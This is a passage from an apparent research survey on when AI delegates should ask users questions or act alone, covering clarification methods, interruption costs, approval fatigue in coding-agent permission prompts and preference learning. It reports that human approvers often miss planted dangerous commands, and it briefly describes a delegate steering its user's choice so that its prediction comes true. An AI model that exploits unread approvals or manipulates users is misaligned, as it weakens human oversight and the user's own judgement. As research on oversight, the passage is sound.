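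*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article summarising the paper, reports that the same model solved 54.8% of tasks without asking questions and 70.4% with the full descriptions. The pair asked about three questions on each of 68.8% of the tasks. It lost very little by not asking on the rest, where it solved 76.9% and the agent that never asked solved 77.6%. These figures imply that on the tasks where the pair did ask, the success rate rose from about 44% to 66%. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, while the pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages. Another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions.

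In the table above, the same kind of detector found only 24% of the needed questions. The two tests measured different things. *Ask or Assume?* measured whether the code worked, and an agent can write working code after asking only some of the needed questions, especially if the answers contain more than it asked for. Fang and colleagues counted the questions themselves, and they used other models set to low reasoning effort. So the 69.4% shows that a detector can improve results a lot, but not that it finds most of the missing information.

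A designer can also train the detector. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a classifier that learns to recognise unclear programming requests and a separately trained model that writes the question. Because such a classifier depends on its training examples, one trained on programming requests would be unlikely to detect that a dinner booking lacks the number of guests.

### Checking that the answer would matter

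One of the methods in the table writes several programs from the same request and asks a question when they behave differently. But programs also differ because some contain mistakes, and only 17% of the questions this method asked were needed. CONTRA checks each question separately:

1. The model proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It drops questions that don't affect what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers.
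3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on the same inputs.
4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most of the first group agree on one result and most of the second group agree on another.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time and skips any that earlier replies have settled.

A delegate could do something similar by planning the trip to Leeds twice, once assuming that its user minds changing trains and once assuming that she doesn't. If both plans use the 11:00, it doesn't need to ask her whether she minds. This resembles Li and colleagues' rule of asking when different readings of a request lead to different actions, but here the delegate works out each plan in full instead of estimating what it would do.

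Models often ask for things the user has already told them. When Fang and colleagues removed their check for such questions, the share of GPT-5-mini's questions that were needed fell from 36% to 26%. Even the full method failed to ask 62% of the needed questions. It also relies on running programs, which takes little compute and does no harm. A delegate can compare two plans for a dinner, but it can't hold both dinners to see which one goes better.

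### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training gives a model few examples of good questions, so some researchers reward questions whose answers help the model reply better. STaR-GATE (2024) used simulated people whose profiles the questioning model couldn't see. A second model, which could see the profiles, wrote the target replies. STaR-GATE rewarded a question if the person's answer made the questioning model more likely to give the target reply, then trained that model on its own best questions.

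*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies the idea to agents that use tools, rewarding each question by how much it raises the probability of the user's true goal. Not asking earns zero, so an unhelpful question gains nothing over not asking. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 records of simulated shop tasks, then paired it with five larger agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

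| | No questions | Untrained 8B model asks | Trained 1.7B model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks solved | 22.8% | 21.9% | 24.2% |
| Airline tasks solved | 24.5% | 24.0% | 29.9% |
| Questions per task | 0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The trained model did better with fewer questions, and most of the gain came on airline tasks, which it had not seen in training. But the agents failed on about three-quarters of all the tasks, and missing information explains only part of that. The smallest of the five agents solved 18.0% of tasks when it had the full request from the start, 17.8% when it had the vague request and the trained model's questions, and 15.4% when it had the vague request and no questions.

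A model can also earn the reward with a vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" if the simulated user reveals her goal whatever it asks. The researchers therefore had the user give details only in reply to a specific and relevant question. When they instead rewarded questions that a language model judged to be good, success on shop tasks rose by the same amount as with their method, but success on airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. The main obstacle to using the reward for a personal delegate is that it requires knowing the user's true goal, which the researchers knew because they had written it. A delegate's maker would have to treat the user's final choice as her goal, even when she had settled for less than she wanted.

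### Asking as one more action

*Knowing When to Ask*, an essay about its author's 2026 conference paper, criticises methods that treat whether to ask and what to do as separate decisions. In its alternative, the model rates asking on the same scale as each possible next step and takes the highest-scoring option. The test was customs classification, which assigns a product to one of about 30,000 categories through a series of narrowing choices. A wrong early choice rules out the right category.

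The ratings distinguish two situations that a single confidence figure can confuse. In the first, no option looks right, as when neither train gets the user to Leeds on time. In the second, one option looks better than the others, but the model rates asking higher still. The next step was correct about 50% of the time after questions of the first kind and 74% after the second. This doesn't prove that the second kind of question helped more, because a decision with one clearly better option is probably easier, and the model might have got it right without asking.

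The method needs no cutoff, but it depends on the model rating its own options accurately. A delegate that is too sure of the 11:00 option will also rate asking too low. The ratings also don't explicitly include stakes, which agents may not consider unprompted. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent set-ups, including Claude Code and Codex, on 69 kinds of server-maintenance task with unclear instructions. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, and signs that a mistake would do wide damage had only a weak effect on what they did.

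### When the answer comes too late

A delegate can ask a good question too late, after it has done the work that depends on the answer. If it has booked a train, a hotel and a restaurant in Leeds and then learns that the meeting is in York, all three bookings are useless. A late answer about which card to use would affect only the payments.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They took 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a set of long agent tasks with details deliberately removed. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, they received the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task normally takes with the full request. The detail was a goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the tool-use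 tasks, where timing had the strongest effect.

| Missing detail | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Context | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

An answer about the goal added 38 points at the 10% mark and almost nothing by the halfway mark. Answers about inputs helped less at first, but their benefit fell more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some data for themselves. The constraint row can't be used to judge timing, because agents did just as badly when they had the rule from the start, and the context row comes from only five combinations of task and model. Counting success in any of three attempts also overstates how well a delegate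 would do, since it usually gets one attempt at a task like booking a train. An agent with a 40% chance on each attempt would score 78% (1 − 0.6³).

The results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. On the programming tasks, an answer at the 90% mark beat no answer for all four kinds of detail. For goals, the figures were 71% and 46%. On the tool-use tasks, late answers about inputs did worse than no answer, but late answers about goals made almost no difference.

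In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions whenever they liked, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages fall well after the point where an answer about the goal has lost most of its value. Claude completed 11% of its tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, too few to show which model asked better questions. A delegate should therefore confirm what its user wants before it books anything, and can check the user's diary and past trips before asking about the rest.

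### Different models pursue different things

A delegate may also interview a new user to learn about her, and it must then decide which parts of her life are worth asking about. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) studied how much that decision depends on the model.

The researchers paired each of 142 short arguments on political and social questions with 71 possible objectives, such as making the case for compulsory voting. Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether each argument was worth pursuing for each objective. Each model's score was the probability it assigned to "Yes".

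Most correlations between two models' scores were between 0.20 and 0.60. All the models gave high scores to an argument about multi-party systems when the objective was to adopt such a system. When the objective was to oppose collectivism, two Llama models and a Gemma model scored the same argument at 0.97 or higher, but the Qwen models scored it at or near zero. The study doesn't establish which models were right, and it didn't test the largest commercial models. If this disagreement carries over to personal delegates, a user whose delegate switches to a new model could find that it asks about different things and lacks different information about her.

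### Users who haven't decided

All these methods assume that the user has the answer. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin argue that she often doesn't, because she has never thought about the matter or doesn't know enough to have a view. They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

- a buyer can state her preference on some features at once, such as price;
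- she knows what she likes about others, such as a neckline, only when she sees examples;
- she needs an explanation before she can judge the rest, such as the difference between two fabrics.

In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. Each person saw a question about each of ten features and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help on at least one feature. People went on to state a preference after 85% of requests for examples and 75% of requests for explanations. Gender was the only feature that everyone responded to in the same way, so a delegate can't use a fixed list of what people will know. The study counted any written preference as a success, and didn't check whether people would still hold it a week later or like the sweater.

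Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test with simulated users who started with only a few preferences. Each of the 300 users had a hidden target, an item that a real person had bought or rated highly in a dataset of clothes, films or books. An agent talked to the user for up to five turns, searched the catalogue and recommended five items. The user picked one using only the preferences she had formed by then.

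When given the user's full list of preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target item 94.3% of the time. When it had to talk to the user instead, she ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% on any of the three sets. GPT-5.2 reached 57.0% when a question was enough to bring out any preference, and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations. No model offered explanations unprompted, and in a fifth of its questions GPT-5.2 asked the user to confirm something she had already said.

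The agents did better when their examples taught the user something. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's item descriptions with complete ones raised its average from 36% to 46%. Giving agents the user's past ratings or purchases lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, which covered two models on all three sets.

### Predicting a choice she hasn't made

If the user hasn't formed a preference, the delegate's chance of predicting her choice correctly depends on what she learns before choosing. Suppose she would take the 11:00 train 80% of the time if the delegate simply asked her, but only 40% of the time if she first saw that it involves a tight connection. A delegate that predicts her quick answers can be perfectly calibrated at 80% and still book a train that she would usually have rejected after a minute's reading.

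The better target seems to be the choice the user would make if she knew the relevant facts, but a delegate rarely has data on that. Her history records what she chose given what she knew at the time. If she never noticed connections when booking, her past bookings don't show her preferences about them.

This also changes which question is worth asking. Suppose the delegate is 60% sure which train she would choose if she knew the facts, and a wrong booking wastes an hour. Asking only "Which train?" takes her 3 minutes, and her answer matches her informed choice 70% of the time. Asking her to compare the two journeys takes 5 minutes and raises that to 95%.

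| What the delegate does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Books its best guess | 0.40 × 60 = 24 minutes |
| Asks which train | 3 + 0.30 × 60 = 21 minutes |
| Shows her both journeys, then asks | 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 8 minutes |

The bare question looks better under the usual calculation, which treats her answer as correct, because it saves her 2 minutes. But it also leaves her with a 30% chance of a booking she would regret.

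Helping her decide also lets the delegate influence her choice. It chooses which journeys to show and which facts to mention, so it can make its prediction come true. If it expects her to want the 11:00 and mentions only that the 07:00 means an early start, she will probably agree, and it will record a correct prediction. A high accuracy score could therefore mean either that the delegate knows its user or that it steers her. The user can learn how she feels about some features by trying them. For example, a refundable purchase lets her find out whether she minds a quiet coach without the delegate telling her what to think.

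This problem is smaller for a traveller on her fortieth trip to Leeds, who has probably settled her preferences by now. It also partly affects Saracay and colleagues' own shopping test. Their simulated users discover preferences that the hidden item has already fixed, whereas a real user's preference might depend on which sweaters she saw first. Saracay and colleagues also assume that one example or explanation is enough and that users never change their minds, which probably makes the simulated users easier to help than real ones.

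### Simulated users are too helpful

Almost all the results in this section come from language models playing the user, and these simulated users are often more cooperative than people. Shim, Song and colleagues criticise existing simulators for this in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* has the complete problem description and knows which files need to change, whereas someone reporting a fault usually doesn't. In Gulati and colleagues' free-asking test, a simulated user answered any question with exactly the missing information.

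*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) shows how much a user's wording can matter. GPT-4o helped two simulated users with coding and maths problems. It scored 74.6% when the user was another copy of GPT-4o, which made its requests simply and directly. The score fell to 57.4% when the user was a model built to write more like real people, which made the same requests in looser words.

A generous simulated user can also change which method wins, because it rewards vague questions as much as precise ones. This matters more than an equal drop in every method's score, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Poor answers can also do harm. In the customs test, lowering answer quality cut accuracy by 18.8 points, more than the largest gain from ideal answers (16.2 points), though the two figures may come from different models.

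Tests with real people are small or indirect. The 25 sweater shoppers answered prepared questions without using a working agent, and the nine people who reviewed REVOIR's conversations had not taken part in them. Saracay and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Kim and others, who trained agents on simulated users with layered preferences and found that real users were more satisfied with the resulting agents. This suggests simulated users can be good enough to train on, even if they produce scores that are too high.

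Real users, unlike most simulated ones, can also reply that they don't know. For each kind of question, a delegate's maker could count how often users reply "whichever" or don't answer. High counts would show which questions the delegate should replace with examples or an explanation.

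## What interruptions cost and what happens to approval

The train calculations counted every question as 3 minutes lost and assumed that the user reads what her delegate sends. Neither assumption is reliable. A question disrupts her more at some moments than at others, and if she has approved 50 requests today, she may approve the next one without looking at it.

### Twelve emails and a supervisor

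In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, most of them German students, play a human resources manager with a full inbox. Each participant answered three batches of 12 emails, one of them without interruptions. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes, either with questions about staffing or with unrelated ones, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

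| | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (20-point scale) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (20-point scale) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The minutes don't include time spent talking to the supervisor. Interrupted people answered the emails faster and made no more mistakes. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up, and write a little less, to make up for the time they expect to lose. But interrupted people were more stressed and frustrated after only 20 minutes, and the experiment was too short to tell whether they would get used to the interruptions or tire over a working day.

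The subject of the questions made no difference to speed. A delegate therefore can't assume that a question about trains is cheap because its user is already planning the trip. Minutes also look like a poor unit for the price of a question. By lost time alone, these interruptions cost nothing beyond the time it took to answer them, and the harm appeared only in the ratings. (The popular claim that people need 23 minutes to get back to work after an interruption, often credited to Mark, is not a result of this experiment.)

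### Interruptions at a real desk

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 colleagues at Microsoft for two weeks and found interruptions much more disruptive. Email alerts arrived about four times an hour and instant messages about three times. They counted a switch to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert as a response to it.

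After an email alert, people took an average of 9.5 minutes to return to any program they had left. Those who had responded at once then took another 16.5 minutes to resume the work itself. For instant messages, the figures were 8 and 11 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to return to the window they had been using. Students in the laboratory had nothing else to switch to, but office workers who opened one email went on to open and send others at several times their usual rate.

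These figures overstate the time lost to an alert, because people spent some of that time on work they would have done anyway. All the participants interviewed said they also checked email without an alert. The times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes around the 16.5-minute average.

How the delegate asks can reverse both decisions in the train example. Suppose it emails its question, and the user leaves her work for 26 minutes and wastes half of that time. She loses 13 minutes, while booking the hard-to-rebook train at 80% confidence has an expected loss of 12, so the delegate should book. If she can instead answer from a notification in one minute, the delegate should ask even about the easy-to-rebook train, where booking has an expected loss of 2 minutes.

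A question in a corner of the screen may also do less harm than one that covers her work. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people went back sooner to windows that had stayed at least three-quarters visible than to mostly hidden ones.

### Waiting for a natural break

A delegate can further reduce disruption by choosing when to ask. *Counting the Wait* (2026), a paper on delays imposed by computer systems, summarises earlier experiments in which interruptions between tasks disrupted people less than interruptions in the middle of one, while random timing raised their workload. *Souffleur* (2026), on displays for voice assistants, adds that people resume faster if they get a warning first and rehearse what they were about to do. So a delegate could wait until the user finishes a meeting or sends an email, show a small sign that it has a question, and let her open it when she is ready.

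The Microsoft logs are weaker evidence for letting her choose the moment. People who delayed answering an email alert, by 7.5 minutes on average, seemed to use the time to finish a paragraph or paste something they had copied. They still took almost 16 minutes to resume their work, about as long as people who switched at once. This is not a fair test of waiting, because people may have delayed for the emails that needed the longest replies.

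Research on AI assistants that offer help unprompted has mostly involved programmers. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared an assistant that times its offers based on the programmer's activity with one that waits for a prompt. According to *Precision Proactivity* (2025), which reviews this work, programmers using the proactive assistant spent less time interpreting its help but were disrupted more, especially when its actions were unclear or badly timed. The review also says that offers of help work more consistently at transitions, such as the end of a subtask, and that few studies track the burden on users over long use. *Souffleur* reports that no known study examines how people resume a conversation with a voice agent. Developers of a delegate therefore have to measure how disruptive its questions are or guess from studies of email and phone calls.

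### What users of a coding agent do

The best data on approval requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people's use of it differs with experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
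| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a user who approves each action before it runs has little reason to interrupt, so the second row partly follows from the first. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The 40% figure comes from users at their 750th session, and people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before then.

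The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 turns, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request, so about half concerned what the user wanted. Another 11% were to request approval, and most of the rest were to get test results or passwords. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

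Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the acceptance rate at 97%.

Programmers describe the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with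 agents and files, and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the request told the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

### What a 97% acceptance rate can mean

A high acceptance rate could mean that the agent proposes good actions or that the user approves requests without reading them. Suppose a user rejects every bad proposal she reads and approves everything else. Each row below then gives a 97% acceptance rate.

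| Proposals she would reject if she read them | Share of requests she reads |
|---|---|
| 3% | 100% |
| 6% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 10% |

Approval counts don't distinguish an excellent delegate from one that is wrong three times in ten. If a user reads one request in ten and approves the rest unread, a delegate that is right 80% of the time gets approval for 98% of its proposals. A delegate that treats each approval as a correct prediction will also misjudge its own calibration.

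Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. They may, but the gap could also arise because a plan contains many steps. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, and rejected a plan when they objected to any of them, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans without paying any more attention.

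Measuring attention directly requires planting a mistake. For the same article, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check built by Anthropic blocked 89% of the same commands.

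Anthropic published these figures to justify making that check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. But the low starting rate is striking, given that 77% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

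### When she approves without reading

In the example of the hard-to-rebook train, the expected loss is 12 minutes. Suppose the delegate sends an approval request, "Book the 11:00?" If the user approves nine in ten requests without reading them, this one averts at most 1.2 minutes of that loss on average, and less if she sometimes misreads it. If every request disrupts her work for 3 minutes, sending this one does more harm than good. If an unread approval takes only a few seconds, the request is still worth sending, but the delegate will treat the whole 12-minute loss as averted when at least 10.8 minutes of it remain.

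Users are less likely to answer a clarifying question without thinking than to approve a request without thinking. They can't answer "The 07:00 or the 11:00?" by tapping "yes", although a hurried user may choose whichever option comes first.

With the catch rates from the tester study, the request averts an expected loss of 2 minutes early in a session (0.17 × 12) and 0.6 minutes after 50 prompts (0.05 × 12). Its value depends on how many other requests she has received. The threshold and value-of-information formulas omit this because they treat each question separately. If the prompts caused a steady decline in the catch rate, each extra prompt would lower it by about 0.24 percentage points. With ten decisions like the train still to come that day, a trivial request would add 17 seconds to her expected loss from them (10 × 0.0024 × 12 minutes), on top of the time it takes to tap it.

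### Sending fewer requests

Suppose a delegate makes 60 decisions in a week. Five have an expected loss of 12 minutes each, and the other 55 half a minute each. The user takes half a minute to read a request and 6 seconds to approve one unread. The reading times are invented.

| | Asks about all 60, she reads 1 in 10 | Asks about 5, she reads 1 in 10 | Asks about 5, she reads 8 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
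| Loss averted, minutes | 8.8 | 6.0 | 48.0 |
| Her time, minutes | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Net benefit, minutes | 0.4 | 5.3 | 45.9 |

Ranking requests by expected loss helps even if she reads no more carefully than before, because the 55 minor requests take nearly three times as much of her time as they save. But most of the possible gain depends on the assumption that she will read a short list carefully.

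The evidence for that assumption is weak. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants approved or denied every action. Others saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

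| | Asked about everything | Model chose | User set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Seconds spent, including setting rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who saw ten requests spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw 18, but approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. Eighteen requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to cause fatigue, since the testers' lowest catch rate came after 50. Unrequested actions can also be welcome. For example, nearly everyone who was asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight.

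The group with rules did worst because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the requests they received. This is discouraging for standing authorisation, which saves requests only if users will commit in advance. The approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" didn't see the requests that rule blocked, and they were probably the people most likely to refuse them. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others.

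Grouping questions saves time because the user is interrupted only once. Suppose a question asked on its own takes her 3 minutes, 1 to answer and 2 to get back to work. Six separate questions take 18 minutes, but six together take 8, a saving of about 1.7 minutes each. If there is a 5% chance that the hard-to-rebook train sells out before the evening list of questions, however, waiting adds an expected loss of 3 minutes, which is more than grouping saves. The delegate should therefore ask about that train at once and keep the other questions for the evening. People also seem to dislike leaving all confirmation to the end of a task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points.

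A limited budget of questions forces the delegate to rank them. If it may ask five a week and the sixth-best would avert a loss of 8 minutes, the budget has in effect raised the threshold for asking from 3 minutes saved to 8. A user may find "five questions a week" easier to set than a threshold in minutes. But in some weeks a sixth question might prevent the loss of a whole day, so the delegate needs to be able to exceed the limit for serious decisions. It also has to judge the stakes correctly, and the server-maintenance agents described earlier barely changed their behaviour when a mistake could do wide damage.

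However many requests a delegate sends, each one should show what is at stake. "Book the 11:00, £65, no refund?" lets a user who is skimming see why the request matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests requests that organise the evidence around the combined consequences of an agent's steps, since an action that looks harmless alone can complete something the user has forbidden.

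Anthropic's remedy is to replace most approval requests with the automatic check, which has been the default for new sessions on its main paid plans since August 2026. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. Such a check could stop a personal delegate from deleting its user's photographs, but it couldn't determine which train she wants.

### Approval as a record

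A defender of the permission view can accept all this and still want the delegate to ask, because approval leaves a record of who decided. If the booking goes wrong, the user, her employer and her bank can all see that she said yes. Even if she approved the request without reading it, she had the chance to refuse. In the gym case, such a record would have settled whether Andrew knew about the cancellation.

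But the log may show only that she tapped a button. Under the agency rules described earlier, a principal who approves an act afterwards is bound only if she knew the important facts, and someone who approves nine in ten requests without reading them usually doesn't know those facts. In Yan's group with rules, participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. If responsibility were assigned from a log of that day, the users would be responsible for 90% of those actions, which would protect the agent's maker more than the users. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much they had stopped.

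The record would be more useful if it included what the request displayed and how long she had it open, since an approval after half a second differs from one after a minute. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue.

Anthropic argues on similar grounds that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, but its data on the testers support its argument when the steps are routine. For high-stakes changes to live systems, it still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves.

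## What an answer is worth beyond the decision at hand

The train calculations covered a single booking. When rebooking is easy, acting on a guess that is 80% likely to be right loses the user 2 minutes on average and asking "Which train?" takes her 3, so the delegate books without asking. But she may travel to Leeds twenty times this year. If her answer applies to every trip, asking once takes 3 minutes and saves an average of 2 minutes a trip. Asking then saves time overall from the second trip, and over twenty trips it saves 37 minutes.

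This depends on what the 80% means. The delegate may be 80% sure that she always prefers the later train, in which case one answer removes the doubt for good. Or it may have seen that she takes the later train on four mornings in five, for reasons it can't identify. Her answer today then barely helps it predict her choice next week, so asking has almost no value beyond today's trip. The calculations below assume her preference is steady.

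### When a mistake teaches the same thing

If the user complains whenever the delegate books the wrong train, the delegate learns as much from her first complaint as it would from an answer. It books the 11:00, with a 20% chance of wasting 10 minutes, and gets every later booking right. The expected loss over all her trips is 2 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for asking, so acting first is better even over twenty trips.

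Users don't report every mistake, though. The table shows the expected loss in minutes if the delegate keeps booking the 11:00 until the user objects, and she reports only some wrong bookings.

| Wrong bookings she reports | 1 trip | 2 trips | 5 trips | 20 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| One in ten | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
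| Delegate asks before the first trip | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the user reports more than two-thirds of wrong bookings, acting first is better however often she travels, ignoring the time she spends complaining. But when a wrong booking wastes an hour, acting first loses an expected 12 minutes on the first trip alone, so the delegate should ask even if she reports every mistake. Asking early is therefore most useful when mistakes are serious or go unreported. On the HABERMOLT website, few users ever revised an opinion that an agent wrote for them, though few of the opinions may have needed revision.

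A complaint can also be less informative than an answer. "Not that one" identifies the user's preference if there were two trains to choose from, but rules out only one option if there were twelve hotels.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of learning. Forty simulated users with unusual tastes asked a household robot for things like their favourite drink, and another twenty asked an agent to buy one of three products or none. After a learning period, the agents did new tasks for the same users without help.

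| What the agent could learn from | Household tasks right | Purchases right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3% | 27.8% |
| Answers to its questions | 54.1% | 34.4% |
| Corrections after mistakes | 67.9% | 38.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 41.3% |

Agents that could ask did better on their first tasks because they avoided early mistakes, but by the end agents had learned more from corrections than from answers. The test favours corrections because the simulated users reported every mistake and, in the shopping tasks, named the feature that was wrong.

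### Why a one-step rule never asks

The choice between acting on the best current guess and giving up some immediate reward to learn more is called the exploration-exploitation trade-off. The usual example is a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to decide how often to try a machine that looks worse than the current favourite. Trying it is more worthwhile at the start of the evening than on the last coin, because the gambler can use what he learns on every later coin.

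The value-of-information formula counts only how much an answer would improve the next action, so it ignores the answer's use in later decisions. Suppose a delegate expects to lose 2 minutes per trip by booking without asking, and a question takes 3 minutes. If it applies the formula separately to each of twenty trips, it will never ask, and will lose an expected 40 minutes to avoid one 3-minute question whose answer would have served for all of them.

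*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding up an answer's expected gains over all the later tasks that would use it, then subtracting the one-off burden of asking, which includes the user's effort and the risk of disclosing something private. If every use brings the same gain, the agent should ask when the expected number of uses exceeds the burden divided by the gain per use. In the train example, that ratio is 3/2, so two trips are enough to justify asking.

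They tested this on 180 invented users. Each had 27 attributes, such as a seat preference or a hotel budget, and the agent started without about half of them. It then did tasks of 16 kinds, including flights, dinners and meetings. Each task earned up to 1 point, and asking questions reduced the score. Over 20 tasks, the agent lacked 576 preferences that were worth asking about, including 198 that were worth asking about only because it could reuse the answers in later tasks. A rule that counted only the current task, adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, obtained 10 of the 198. The rule that counted later tasks obtained 159.

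The effect on the total score was much smaller. These are the results over ten tasks:

| Rule | Questions per user | Score after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Count the current task only | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Count later tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Perfect foresight | 2.1 | 7.06 |

The gain of 0.09 from counting later tasks could be chance, though it grew from about zero with one task to 0.18 with 20, as the theory predicts. Delegates using the rule also asked too many questions. A planner given every answer and every future task needed only 2.1 questions, and over 20 tasks it asked about fewer than half of the 198 preferences. It never needed to ask about a preference before the first task that used the answer. So a delegate can wait until its user's first train journey to ask about trains, provided that it then counts the answer's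 value for later journeys.

The agent didn't need a good forecast of those later tasks either. It did as well when it assumed all 16 kinds were equally likely as when it used a language model's predictions, though Wang and colleagues note that their tasks may be unusually evenly spread. The test's main limitation is that the agent could learn only by asking, so we can't tell whether waiting for complaints would have worked better.

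### Learning one person's tastes

An answer is more useful if it also applies to choices that look different. Bayesian preference elicitation aims for this by estimating how much a person cares about each feature of an option. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a flight-booking agent that keeps a weight for each feature, such as airline or price. It updates the weights over a series of bookings and uses them to choose among flights it hasn't seen.

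Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined this approach with GPT-4 to recommend news articles:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. A statistical model keeps many possible sets of weights for the user.
3. The model finds the comparison between two options whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.
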